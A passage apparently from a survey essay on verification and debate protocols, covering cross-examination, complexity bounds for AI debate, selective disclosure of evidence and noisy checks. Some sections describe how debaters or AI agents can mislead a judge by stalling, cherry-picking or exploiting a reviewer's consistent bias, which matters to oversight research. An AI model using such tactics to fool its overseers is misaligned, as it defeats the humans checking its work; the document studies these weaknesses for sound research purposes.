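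Their main tool is *cross-examination*, which represents the function as a circuit of gates, each computing the AND or OR of two bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, its claimed value and the two inputs, and decides against Alice if the value doesn't follow from the inputs. With s gates, naming one takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits.

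A circuit with four gates can decide whether at least two of three references are good. Suppose an applicant of type 100 plays Alice and the rival plays Bob. The applicant has to claim that the last gate outputs 1, because otherwise the rival names that gate and wins.

| Gate | Rule | True value | Applicant's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference 1 AND reference 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Reference 1 OR reference 2 | 1 | 1 |
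| 3 | Gate 2 AND reference 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Gate 1 OR gate 3 | 0 | 1 |

The rival uses two bits to name gate 3. The employer reads the claims for gates 3 and 2, both 1, and phones reference 3, which is bad. Since 1 AND 0 is 0, the claim for gate 3 is false. The employer has read five bits in all. The applicant could have lied about a different gate but had to lie somewhere, because if every claimed value followed from its gate's inputs, all the claims would be true and the last gate would be 0.

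A protocol in which the employer reads few bits can still require more than one phone call. If the rival names gate 2, the employer has to phone both reference 1 and reference 2. Another protocol in the paper, which adapts a game by Karchmer and Wigderson, always ends with one call. It starts at the last gate and works backwards until it reaches a reference. At each OR gate the applicant picks an input that she says is 1, and at each AND gate the rival picks an input that he says is 0. The employer reads at most one bit per level of the circuit plus the reference itself, which makes four bits here. Naming two references and letting the rival choose between them is a shorter game of this kind. The walk backwards is long in a deep circuit, whereas the length of cross-examination depends only on the number of gates.

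For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, Alice writes 1,048,576 values and the judge reads only 23 bits, 20 to identify the gate Bob names and 3 for the values at its inputs and output. Alice must write all the values before Bob names a gate, because otherwise she could adjust the values around it. The judge also has to know how the circuit is wired, and the 23 bits don't include that information.

The main theorem concerns PSPACE/poly, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and a polynomially long advice string that depends only on the input's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that these are exactly the problems for which the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n, where n is the length of the input. Every problem in the class has a polynomial-length debate that a polynomial-size circuit can judge. To show that O(log n) bits are enough, they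 apply cross-examination to this circuit. After the debate, Alice also writes down the value of every gate in the circuit, and Bob names a faulty one. If the circuit has m gates, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits.

Conversely, a judge who reads only O(log n) bits of the transcript can reach only polynomially many positions in it, counting every possible value of those bits. So the debaters can drop the rest of the transcript, and a polynomial-size table, supplied as advice, can replace the judge.

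The bound is also nearly the best possible. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge has to be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least log₂ n bits. For an input of a million bits and a judging circuit with n³ gates, cross-examination requires reading only about 63 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 queries are enough for an input of this size however complex the problem, but their theorem does not guarantee this.

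Letting the judge toss coins and err up to a third of the time lowers the bound by at most three bits. This is compatible with an older theorem by Condon and colleagues, which Feigenbaum describes, where a coin-tossing referee settles any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. That referee also reads the whole input, which doesn't count toward the constant, and the players encode their moves so that errors show up in many places.

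### Delegating a computation

Refereed games can help a client who pays others to run a long program. Kol and Raz suggest giving the same job to two competing cloud companies. If at least one is reliable, the client can identify the correct answer with high probability, even without knowing which company to trust. Kol and Raz credit Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2012) with independently proposing this use and proving a similar result for one-round protocols.

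Irving and colleagues' halving argument gives a simple version for a program without randomness. Suppose the program has 2²⁰ steps and the two companies report different final states. The client asks both for the state halfway through. If they agree on it, the error is in the second half; if not, there is already an error in the first. After 20 halvings, the companies agree about the state before some step and disagree about the state after it. The client runs that step and sees who is wrong.

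Kol and Raz reduced the communication for programs written as circuits. For a circuit with s gates and d levels, an earlier single-prover protocol needs communication proportional to d, up to factors of log s. Two competing provers can match that in one round, or reduce it to a power of log s with a number of rounds that grows more slowly than log d. The client must evaluate an encoded form of the input at one random point, which takes nearly linear time.

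The referee can also be a much simpler machine. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, uses a referee with a fixed amount of memory, however long the input, to settle every problem solvable in polynomial time. The debaters argue about a machine that reads the input with several heads. In each round, the referee secretly picks one head, follows it, and rejects if the prover misreports what that head reads. The opponent can end a round as soon as the prover lies about another head, which keeps the lie from trapping the referee in an endless simulation. For a machine with four heads, Gezer's formula gives 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses for an error of at most 1%.

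### One fact or one step

In all these protocols, two parties narrow a large dispute down to something small that the referee can check.

| Dispute | What the opponent supplies | What the referee must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Three references | The choice of a reference | One fact, by phone |
| Two lawyers | A document | That the document disproves the claimed level |
| Number of primes | A choice of half in each round | Whether one number is prime |
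| Circuit | The name of a gate | One gate, whose inputs may be facts |
| Delegated program | A different account of the states | One step of the program |

Anyone who knows the rules can check a step of a computation, but checking a fact requires access to the world, which argument can't replace. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. In the circuit for the references, if the rival names gate 3 and the employer can't phone reference 3, the employer has only one person's word against another's.

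In AI debate, the smallest question may be neither kind. In the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI system writes out a long chain of reasoning and the other points out a supposed mistake. The verifier then checks either a mechanical step or a single human judgment, such as whether a study of caffeine has a clear methodological flaw. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the chain. Unlike a phone call in the example, these judgments can be uncertain or wrong.

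### When the opponent does not expose the lie

The employer avoids all errors only if the rival always knows the references. If the rival knows them with probability k and otherwise points at random, an applicant with one good reference gets the job with probability (1 − k)/2, and the employer's overall error probability is (3/16)(1 − k). When k = 0, the employer does no better than by tossing a coin to choose which reference to check.

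A bribed rival is worse than a coin toss at choosing which reference to check. Suppose the applicant and her rival each value the job at 1, and he has a one in ten chance of getting it if the employer rejects her. Both gain if she pays him anything between 0.1 and 1 to point to her good reference. Every applicant with one good reference then gets the job, and the error probability is 3/8, twice that of the coin toss. If the employer thinks the rival is bribed with probability b and is otherwise perfectly informed and hostile, it should prefer the coin toss when b exceeds 1/2.

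No such deal is possible in a zero-sum game, because whatever one side gains the other loses. This is one reason it matters that AI debate makes the two systems' rewards exactly opposed. For a yes-no question, opposed rewards also make the usual assumption of an honest prover less demanding. One of the two positions is true, and the prover who defends it has a winning strategy, so she only needs to want to win and be able to find that strategy. She may fail to find it if, for instance, she knows that the other side's argument must contain a flaw but can't locate it. The theorem about O(log n) bits assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether it holds for weaker ones.

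A client can also pay someone to challenge wrong answers. Chen, McCauley and Singh, in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, object that refereed games require one prover to be honest. In their alternative, Arthur hires Merlin to solve a problem and Megan to check his answer, and sets the payments so that Megan gains by agreeing with a correct answer and by contradicting a wrong one. Neither prover has to be honest, and their interests need not be opposed. Such games can solve even more problems than refereed games. But the provers still need unlimited computing power, and they must care about payment differences that can become small as the problem grows.

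### Doing without the opponent

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues replied to the debate researchers with *How to Avoid Debate*. They doubted that two AI systems would have equal abilities and that one of them would be truthful. They asked when a single prover is enough for a computation that consults an oracle. Their main answer is that the computation must be *robust*, meaning that its output does not change if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

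If the computation is robust, a prover must falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers to get a false result accepted, so a random sample is likely to contain a false answer. With ε = 1%, a sample of 300 answers misses every false one less than 5% of the time. One protocol needs a number of oracle questions proportional to 1/ε if the prover is limited to polynomial time. Another works against provers with unlimited computing power but needs more oracle questions when later questions depend on earlier answers.

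This dependence is the hard part, because a prover could change its account of early answers to suit the later ones being checked. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send a *checksum* of the answers at each level before the checking starts. The checksum is a short summary that commits the prover to one version of its answers, much as the applicant has to name both references before the coin toss.

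A single prover can't replace the opponent in every case. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover system works efficiently for all computations with an oracle. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. In the earlier example of a majority of 99 papers, a small sample is enough to check a list of 66 but not a list of 50. An opponent who knows which entries are false can settle either case with one check.

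Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, since people make mistakes, and that repeating questions in different words or asking several people can provide it. Repetition doesn't provide enough robustness for their opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose the contract has 10,000 passages and the verifier's computation takes the majority of five answers about each. Changing three of the 50,000 answers can reverse the verdict, so ε is at most 2/50,000. A protocol that needs on the order of 1/ε questions would then ask about 25,000 questions, while checking every passage once would take 10,000, and an opponent who has found the bad passage needs to point to only that one.

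They also found that a single oracle question is enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial and the prover has limited computing power. Two different low-degree polynomials differ on most inputs, so a prover that lies about one answer must also lie about many others. A database can be rewritten in this form, but nobody has shown that human judgment can.

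## True messages selected to persuade

If a prover sends 83 as a factor of 8,051, the verifier can check that it divides 8,051. It doesn't matter how many other numbers the prover tried first or how badly the prover wants the verifier to accept. A witness like this settles the claim, but most hard evidence only makes a claim more or less likely, so the receiver has to ask how the sender chose it.

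Glazer and Rubinstein begin their paper on the pragmatics of persuasion with an election among ten voters. Someone who knows all ten votes says, truthfully, that three particular voters support candidate A. Suppose each voter is equally likely to support either candidate, so that the chance that A has at least six votes is initially 38%. If the speaker picked three voters at random and all three turned out to support A, the chance rises to 77%. But if the speaker wants A to look like the winner and names three supporters whenever A has at least three, the chance rises only to 40%, because he can name three in about 95% of cases. Naming six supporters would prove that A has a majority, however he picked them.

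*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) studies a sender who has a list of true facts and wants to know whether some selection of them would raise the receiver's belief in a claim to a given level. This problem is NP-complete, so a persuasive selection is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very hard to find. The selection is therefore a witness only that these facts will persuade the receiver, and the claim the receiver comes to believe may still be false. The receiver in this model takes the facts at face value, without asking what the sender left out. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is easy in simple cases, such as when the facts are separate measurements and the sender can report the highest ones.

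### Two facts out of five

In Glazer and Rubinstein's main example, a sender claims that most of five facts support her. The facts are independent and each is equally likely to support her or not, so there are 32 equally likely types. The receiver wants to accept the 16 types with at least three supporting facts. The sender can show facts that support her but cannot fake any. Three supporting facts would be a witness for her claim, but suppose she has time to show only two.

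| Pairs that the receiver accepts | Undeserving types accepted | Deserving types rejected | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two facts | 10 | 0 | 10/32 |
| Two neighbouring facts | 4 | 1 | 5/32 |
| Two of {1, 2, 3}, or both of {4, 5} | 4 | 0 | 4/32 |

If any two supporting facts are enough, all ten types with exactly two pass. Accepting only neighbours (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5) rejects six of these ten, but it also rejects type 10101, who has three supporting facts, no two of them neighbours. The last rule divides the facts into two groups and accepts any two supporting facts from the same group. Anyone with three supporting facts has at least two in one group, so every deserving sender passes. The rule wrongly accepts only the four types whose two supporting facts are in the same group.

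No rule makes fewer than four errors. Whichever two facts a sender of type 11100 shows, one of the types 11000, 10100 and 01100 can show the same two, so the receiver must be wrong about at least one of these four types. There are ten such sets of four, one for each type with exactly three supporting facts. A type with two supporting facts belongs to three of the sets, and a type with three belongs to one. Each type the receiver gets wrong is therefore in at most three sets, so ten sets require at least four errors. (As noted earlier, randomizing the decision does not help when the sender picks the evidence.) A similar count gives at least 16 errors if the sender can show nothing, 10 if she can show one fact, and 0 if she can show three.

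Under the best rule, showing facts 1 and 2 persuades the receiver and showing facts 1 and 4 does not, although all five facts matter equally. Judged only by the facts shown, either pair leaves a 7/8 chance that at least one of the other three facts also supports the sender. But a sender with a third supporting fact could have shown two from the same group, so the receiver can be certain that a sender who shows 1 and 4 has no third and is undeserving. If senders choose at random among the pairs that work, one who shows 1 and 2 has about a 79% chance of being deserving.

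This extra meaning comes entirely from the rule. Any division into three facts and two would work equally well, as long as both sides know it. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that the two sides may use a division they already have in mind. If the facts concern Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, facts about two people of the same gender are more persuasive than facts about a man and a woman. In another of their examples, the sender wants to show that at least two of three random numbers between 0 and 1 are above 0.5, but can reveal only one. One of the best rules is to accept only if the first number is above 0.5. Revealing a first number of 0.6 then persuades the receiver, while revealing a second number of 0.9 does not.

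With five facts, one can find the best rule by hand, but the general problem is hard. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, studied a receiver who knows the probability of every type and the messages each can send. The receiver can easily do at least half as well as the best rule, because either accepting everyone or rejecting everyone is right at least half the time. Hoefer and colleagues proved that no efficient method can guarantee appreciably more than that unless every problem in NP has an efficient solution.

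### Answering one fact with another

A fact can also be more or less persuasive depending on the argument it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education has improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent has just shown that it has got worse in Bangkok. The student has equally solid evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but time to present only one. Of 38 students, half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. In a debate about which television channel is better, 69% of 58 students would answer a report on Tuesday's programmes with one on Wednesday's rather than Thursday's.

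Distance on a map has nothing to do with how much a city proves, so this looks like a fallacy. To show that it need not be one, Glazer and Rubinstein gave the five facts to two debaters. Each fact favours one debater or the other, and the judge wants the debater with the majority to win. Debater 1 shows one fact in his favour, debater 2 answers with one in hers, and the judge decides. This is one of the best rules:

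| Debater 1 shows | Debater 2 wins if she answers with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

Debater 1 can win with fact 1 if fact 2 also favours him, because debater 2 then has no good answer. To win with fact 2, he needs facts 3 and 5 as well. The rule gives the wrong result for three of the 32 combinations. He wrongly wins if only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4, favour him, and he wrongly loses if only facts 1, 3 and 5 do. The minimum is four errors in the earlier problem, where a single debater shows two facts, and five if both debaters must speak at the same time.

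Under this rule, neither fact 1 nor fact 3 answers the other. If the debaters present these two facts, debater 1 wins whichever one he presents. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every best rule contains such a pair, because a best rule has at most eight winning answers, while five facts form ten pairs.

The judge also learns from the answers debater 2 could have given but didn't. If she answers fact 1 with fact 3, she admits that fact 2 is against her. Two facts then favour debater 1, one favours her and two are unknown, so debater 1 has the majority with probability 3/4. If she answers with fact 2 instead, the probability that he has the majority is only 1/5, given how the two debaters play in equilibrium. Similarly, someone who answers Bangkok with Brussels may appear to admit that Manila supports the other side.

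The surveys show which answers people find persuasive, but not that people follow a rule that minimizes errors. Nobody argues by the table above, which is hard to describe in ordinary words. Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, asked how well simpler rules can do. If the facts concern three men and two women, and the debaters can say only "a man" or "a woman", the best rules make seven errors. One of them requires debater 2 to answer a man with a man and a woman with a woman. If the five people stand in a row and she has to answer with a neighbour, the rule makes five errors. Both rules do worse than letting one debater show two people of the same gender, which leads to only four. So a second debater may not help if the rule for answering has to be simple.

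The judge's errors disappear if debater 1 can make a claim instead of showing a fact. He names three facts that he says favour him, and debater 2 wins only if she shows that one of them favours her. The judge sees at most one fact. As in the previous section, the claim would settle the question if true, so debater 2 only has to find a false part.

### Debates that reveal one feature at a time

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies AI debates in which the debaters can only reveal facts. In its *feature debates*, the world is a list of features, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Both debaters know every feature, and each gives an answer. They then take turns revealing N true features each. The judge calculates the expected answer given what they revealed, and the debater whose answer is closer to it wins. The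 judge knows how likely each possible world is but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate finds the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them. If it depends on N + 1 features, the debate can fail badly. Suppose the question is whether at least two of the three references are good, and each debater reveals one feature. Whenever the references are mixed, one debater shows a good one and the other shows a bad one. In all six mixed combinations, the judge ends up assigning a probability of 1/2 that the applicant deserves the job, whether or not the applicant does. By contrast, when the applicant made a claim and a rival chose what to check, one phone call was enough to avoid every error.

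If each debater can reveal two features, the debate gives the right answer even though the question depends on three, because two good references or two bad ones are enough to settle it. Kovařík and Carey's proof extends to any case in which the true answer has a certificate of at most N positions, since an honest debater can reveal the whole certificate without the opponent's help. Debate can go wrong when the certificate is longer, and they describe three ways this can happen.

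Some questions are unfair to one side. To prove that all of K features are 1, a debater has to reveal all K, while the opponent can use his own turns to reveal irrelevant features. Suppose all K are 1, but the judge initially gave each only a 1% chance of being 1. If the honest debater runs out of turns with one feature left to reveal, the judge still gives the true answer a probability of 1%.

In other debates the judge's opinion keeps reversing. Suppose the question is whether the number of 1s is odd, each feature has a 1% chance of being 1, and ten features are still hidden. The judge gives "odd" a probability of 9%. If a debater then reveals a 1, the probability jumps to 92%, and the next 1 brings it back down, so the outcome depends on who speaks last.

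A debater can also stall by revealing a true feature that seems to refute the other side's answer, although another feature would explain it away. The honest debater has to spend a turn revealing that other feature. Enough such problems can use up all her turns, especially if some take several turns to explain.

Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of speaking as a simple test for these failures. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. But an unchanged result can also be far from the truth. In the question about odd and even, suppose each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and neither debater can reveal them all. The judge then learns nothing about the answer and ends at 1/2 whoever speaks last.

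Debates work better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Each fact then multiplies the odds of the claim by a fixed factor, and each debater does best to present the strongest facts on her side. The remaining error depends on how much more evidence one side has left over than the other, which can still be a lot. Suppose 60 facts each double the odds of a claim, 40 each halve them, and each debater has time to present five. The ten facts presented cancel out, so the judge's opinion does not change, but all 100 together would have multiplied the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million.

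### Four examples each

The politician in Heckett and Conitzer's example, who verifies four cases from each of two economists, has the same difficulty. She believes that there have been 40 minimum wage increases, 32 supporting one economist and 8 supporting the other, but she doesn't know which economist the 32 support. Both economists can find four valid examples in either case, so seeing four from each leaves her at even odds. Nine valid examples from one economist would show her that the 32 support that economist.

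The economists differ in how many examples they can choose from. Heckett and Conitzer's politician could announce that she will be more impressed by countries with seven-letter names. The length of a name is irrelevant to wages, but an economist with 32 examples is more likely than one with 8 to find four that fit.

A random ranking uses this difference systematically. The politician publishes a list that ranks every possible set of four examples for each economist in random order, and whoever submits the higher-ranked set wins. Each economist does best to submit the highest-ranked set that she can support. The economist with 8 examples has 70 sets of four to choose from, and the one with 32 has 35,960. The highest-ranked of these 36,030 sets is equally likely to be any of them, so the weaker side wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. Asking for larger sets helps because the number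 of sets grows much faster for the economist with more examples:

| Examples requested from each | Sets for the weaker side | Sets for the stronger side | Chance that the weaker side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| 2 | 28 | 496 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 56 | 4,960 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 70 | 35,960 | 0.2% |

This works even if the economists don't know each other's examples, but the politician can do better if they do. She randomly highlights about one in 222 of the possible sets, separately for each economist. A highlighted set beats an unhighlighted one, and she tosses a coin in advance to decide the winner between each pair of highlighted sets. On average, the stronger economist has 162 highlighted sets and the weaker one has 0.3. If the weaker economist has one highlighted set, about half of the stronger one's 162 beat it, and the stronger one needs only one that does. Even if the weaker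 economist has three, about 20 of the stronger one's sets beat all three. Heckett and Conitzer showed that the error can be below 0.0035%. But the stronger economist has to know which sets her opponent could submit, because otherwise she can't tell which of her own will win.

The gap widens as the difference in options grows. Suppose the deserving debater always has at least m options and the other has at most n. If the debaters don't know each other's options, a random ranking has an error of at most n/(m + n). In some games no rule can do better than n/(2m), so the error can't fall much faster than the ratio n/m. Heckett and Conitzer proved this with a game in which the deserving debater always has the same m options and the other has a random n of them. The undeserving debater picks an option as if he had all m, and he has it with probability n/m. He therefore wins at least n/m times as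 often as he would in an equal contest. If both debaters know all the options, some rules have an error that falls faster than any fixed power of n/m.

If the debaters can't see each other's options, giving the deserving one more options can make errors more likely. Suppose the undeserving debater has one of rock, paper and scissors, and the deserving one has whichever beats it. Under the ordinary rules of the game, the deserving debater always wins. If she has all three instead, she no longer knows which one her opponent has, and no rule has an error probability below 1/6.

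### What the judge has to know in advance

A verifier can check a witness without a prior and without knowing what the prover wants or what else the prover could have sent. The prover needs to know nothing about how the verifier behaves except what it accepts as a witness.

The rules for selected evidence work only if the sender knows them. Suppose the receiver in the five-facts example accepts only two facts from the same group, but senders have never heard of the groups and show two supporting facts at random. Many deserving senders then show facts from different groups, and the error probability rises from 12.5% to 42.5%. The receiver would do better to accept any two facts, which gives an error probability of 31%.

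The judge also has to know how the sender's options depend on the truth. In Heckett and Conitzer's general model, the judge designs the rule knowing the probability of every scenario and each debater's options in it. A fresh random ranking requires less knowledge, because its error is 0.2% no matter which increases belong to which side. The politician only has to be right that the better-supported economist has many more examples. That economist must also be able to find them. If she knows only 12 of her 32, she has 495 sets of four, and the weaker side's chance of winning rises to 12%. The count must also be hard to inflate. If the weaker economist could split each of his 8 cases into two, he would have 1,820 sets and win about 5% of the time with no new evidence. Heckett and Conitzer avoid this by having the politician fix the list of historical periods beforehand.

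The amount of evidence the sender started with matters even when there is only one sender. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, points out that verifying that data are real is easier than verifying that they are complete. Suppose a good drug works for 75% of patients and a bad one for 50%. A company that tests a bad drug on 120 patients gets 60 successes and 60 failures. If it drops 40 of the failures, its data look exactly like those of a company that tested a good drug on 80 patients. A regulator who knows there were 120 patients will notice that 40 are missing, and Gao shows that attempts to mislead then unravel. The less certain the regulator is about the original number, the more companies can gain by dropping patients. Companies with good drugs and little data lose, because the regulator suspects them of dropping patients too.

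Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, found the same dependence when the sender decides which experiments to run. After a public experiment, the sender can run more in private and show only the results she likes. If the receiver knows that she can run at most t more, disclosing t results proves that she is hiding nothing, even if some of the experiments were uninformative. If the receiver is unsure of the maximum, no number of results proves this, and the suspicion can reduce her influence even when she has nothing to hide. Registering trials in advance is meant to prevent this, but it works only if companies report the results. Dai and colleagues cite a count in which only 40.9% of the 4,209 trials required to report in 2018 and 2019 did so within the one-year limit.

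## Checks that can give the wrong answer

In the examples so far, an employer who phones about a reference always learns whether it is good. Suppose instead that a check passes 95% of true claims but also 20% of false ones, and that 30% of all claims are true. Out of 1,000 claims, 285 of the 300 true ones pass, and so do 140 of the 700 false ones. A claim that passes is therefore true with probability 285/425, or about 0.67. A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, whatever those odds were before.

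If false claims can also pass a check, a pass rules nothing out, so it is not hard evidence. It is not cheap talk either, because true claims pass more often than false ones.

### Choosing the test

*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) studies a receiver who can choose among several such tests. The sender reports a type, and the receiver gives her one test τ. If she tries, type t passes with probability π(τ|t). She can also fail on purpose, and the receiver can't tell whether she did. The receiver commits in advance to a test for each report and to a decision after a pass or a fail.

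A test τ is *more discerning* for type t than a test ψ if the receiver can convert results on τ into results on ψ without hurting t or helping anyone else. Let k₁ be the probability of counting a pass on τ as a pass on ψ, and k₀ the probability of counting a fail as a pass. There must be values with k₁ ≥ k₀ such that

π(τ|t)k₁ + (1 − π(τ|t))k₀ = π(ψ|t), and
π(τ|s)k₁ + (1 − π(τ|s))k₀ ≤ π(ψ|s) for every other type s.

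For example, suppose τ passes 95% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified ones, while ψ passes 80% and 40%. A receiver who uses τ but randomly rejects 16% of those who pass accepts 80% of qualified people and only 17% of unqualified ones.

A *most discerning* test for type t is more discerning for t than every other available test. If every type has such a test, the receiver loses nothing by always giving the one for the reported type. Sometimes no such test exists. For example, if a strict test passes 60% of qualified people and 5% of others, and a lenient test passes 99% and 30%, neither can replace the other.

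Hard evidence is the special case in which every pass probability is 0 or 1. In one of Ball and Kattwinkel's examples, each type of sender has her own document, and the receiver asks for the document that matches the sender's report. An honest sender always passes this check, and a liar passes with probability ε. When ε = 0, this is an ordinary disclosure game.

The outcome changes gradually with ε, the probability that the check misses a liar. Suppose students will pay £60 for a product and everyone else will pay £100. A seller who always recognizes students can charge each group its full price. If the check is imperfect and anyone it catches leaves with nothing, a non-student expects to gain £40 × ε by claiming to be a student. To prevent this, the seller has to lower the ordinary price to £(100 − 40ε), which is £92 if one liar in five gets through. If the seller could also impose heavy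 fines, even a weak check would work almost as well as a perfect one.

### Paying to find out

The sender controls the evidence in a disclosure game. Since Townsend's work in 1979, economists have also studied *costly verification*, in which the receiver can obtain the facts without the sender's consent but has to pay for them. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe this as "reversing the property rights over evidence". In the basic models, the check is always accurate, so the receiver makes mistakes only when it chooses not to check.

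Townsend's model relied on payments between the parties, but later ones work without them. Suppose the two departments competing for the dean's job slot have no evidence, but the dean can learn either one's value at a cost of c = 0.08. The values are again uniform on [0,1]. The best rule is to pick a favourite in advance and give it the slot unchecked, unless the other department claims a value above a threshold v*. In that case the dean checks the higher of the two claims and gives that department the slot if the claim is true. The threshold solves

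E[v] = E[max(v, v*)] − c,

which here gives v* = √(2c) = 0.4. After costs, the dean gets 0.61 on average, compared with 0.59 from checking the higher claim every time and 0.50 from never checking.

This rule has the same form as the dean's best rule when departments hold their own evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues explain the resemblance by noting that the dean gives something up to get information in both cases. With costly verification, the dean bears the cost of the check, while with evidence, the dean has to distort the allocation to give departments a reason to show what they have.

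### Certificates that leave room to exaggerate

A sender may also be able to misreport within limits. In an example from *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026), the state is good with probability 1/4, and the sender secretly chooses how to investigate it. She can always stay silent. If her investigation leaves her at least 50% sure that the state is good, she can also send a certificate, so a sender who is 50% sure can present the same certificate as one who is certain. Her payoff is 3 if the receiver ends up at least 80% sure that the state is good, 1 if between 40% and 80% sure, and 0 otherwise.

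Suppose the receiver expects an investigation that leaves the sender either 80% sure that the state is good or certain that it is bad. The sender would then get a certificate 31% of the time, and her average payoff would be 0.94. But she could secretly switch to a weaker investigation that leaves her either 50% sure that the state is good or certain that it is bad, and get a certificate half the time. The receiver therefore takes a certificate to show only a 50% chance that the state is good, and the sender's average payoff is 0.5. If she could also get a stricter certificate that requires her to be 90% sure that the state is good, she would use it and her average payoff would be 0.83.

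When the sender presents the weaker certificate, the state is bad half the time, even though the certificate is genuine and the receiver understands exactly what it means.

### Repeating a check

Complexity theorists accept checks that can err because the verifier can repeat them. The *soundness error* of a protocol is the highest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted. If one run has soundness error s, then n successive runs with fresh coins have soundness error sⁿ, provided the verifier accepts only if every run accepts. A prover can't do better by learning from earlier runs, because s is the limit in each run for every strategy, including those that depend on their outcomes.

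The verifier can calculate the soundness error without a prior, but a receiver needs a prior to turn that error into a belief. In the earlier proof that a number is not a square, the soundness error after ten rounds is 1/1,024. If only one such claim in a million is true, a claim that passes ten rounds is still 99.9% likely to be false. After 40 rounds, the probability that it is false drops to about one in a million.

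If true claims sometimes fail, requiring a pass every time rejects more and more of them, so the verifier can take a majority vote instead. For the check that passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, independent repetition gives these results:

| Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Belief after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Two checks, both must pass | 90% | 4% | 0.91 |
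| Majority of 3 | 99% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Majority of 11 | Over 99.9% | 1.2% | 0.97 |

Errors in a proof system are independent because the verifier can toss new coins each time it repeats the check. If a check instead makes the same errors every time, the same 285 true claims and 140 false ones always pass. The belief that a passing claim is true then stays at 0.67, however many times the check is repeated.

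A human judge may make both consistent and random errors. Suppose a judge's bias makes 10% of false claims look right every time, and random lapses lead the judge to pass each other false claim one time in nine. The judge still passes 20% of false claims overall, so one pass again raises the belief to 0.67. But a second pass raises it only to 0.78 instead of 0.91, and a majority vote over many repetitions raises it only to 0.81. Asking other judges helps only if they do not share the bias.

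These figures assume that false claims arrive at random. If every sender with a false claim knows and exploits the judge's bias, all false claims pass. A pass then lowers the belief slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29, because true claims still fail one time in twenty. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises this concern about AI agents that do safety research, because training pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Shared weights, data and training methods may also make AI systems' work more correlated than different people's work, which is a reason not to count several AI reviewers as independent checks.

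### A judge whose answers vary

In their 2023 paper on AI debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed the judgment oracle, which stands in for the human judge, to be *stochastic*. Each question has a fixed probability of getting a yes, and the oracle answers independently each time, as if a new person had been picked at random from a large pool of raters. Asking the same question enough times therefore reveals what share of raters would say yes, but not whether they are right.

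Small errors in these probabilities can add up. Suppose the earlier contract of 10,000 passages is acceptable only if raters approve every passage. If the probability that they approve each passage drops from 100% to 99.99%, the probability that they approve the whole contract drops from 100% to 37%. A debater could change the result by misstating every probability by a hundredth of a percentage point, which a judge would hardly notice in any single case.

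Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how sensitive the computation may be. Let M be the procedure that the judge would follow with unlimited time, and let O be the oracle. For any other oracle O′, let d be the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities on any one question. M is *K-Lipschitz* at O if, for every O′, replacing O with O′ changes the probability that M outputs yes by less than K times d. For the contract, K is about 10,000. For a procedure that picks one passage at random and returns a rater's verdict on it, K is about 1.

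In this debate protocol, Alice goes through the procedure and states the probability of a yes at each step. She and Bob, the other debater, jointly draw a random number to decide which answer to continue with. If Bob thinks a probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The verifier puts that one question to many raters and compares the share who say yes with Alice's figure. The honest debater wins at least three times in five, so taking the majority result of 135 independent debates gives the wrong verdict less than 1% of the time.

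The number of human answers per debate grows with K² but not with the length of the procedure. Even for K = 1, however, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The protocol also saves nothing unless K is small compared with the square root of the number of steps, so it does not help with the contract.

### Giving probabilities to the parts of an argument

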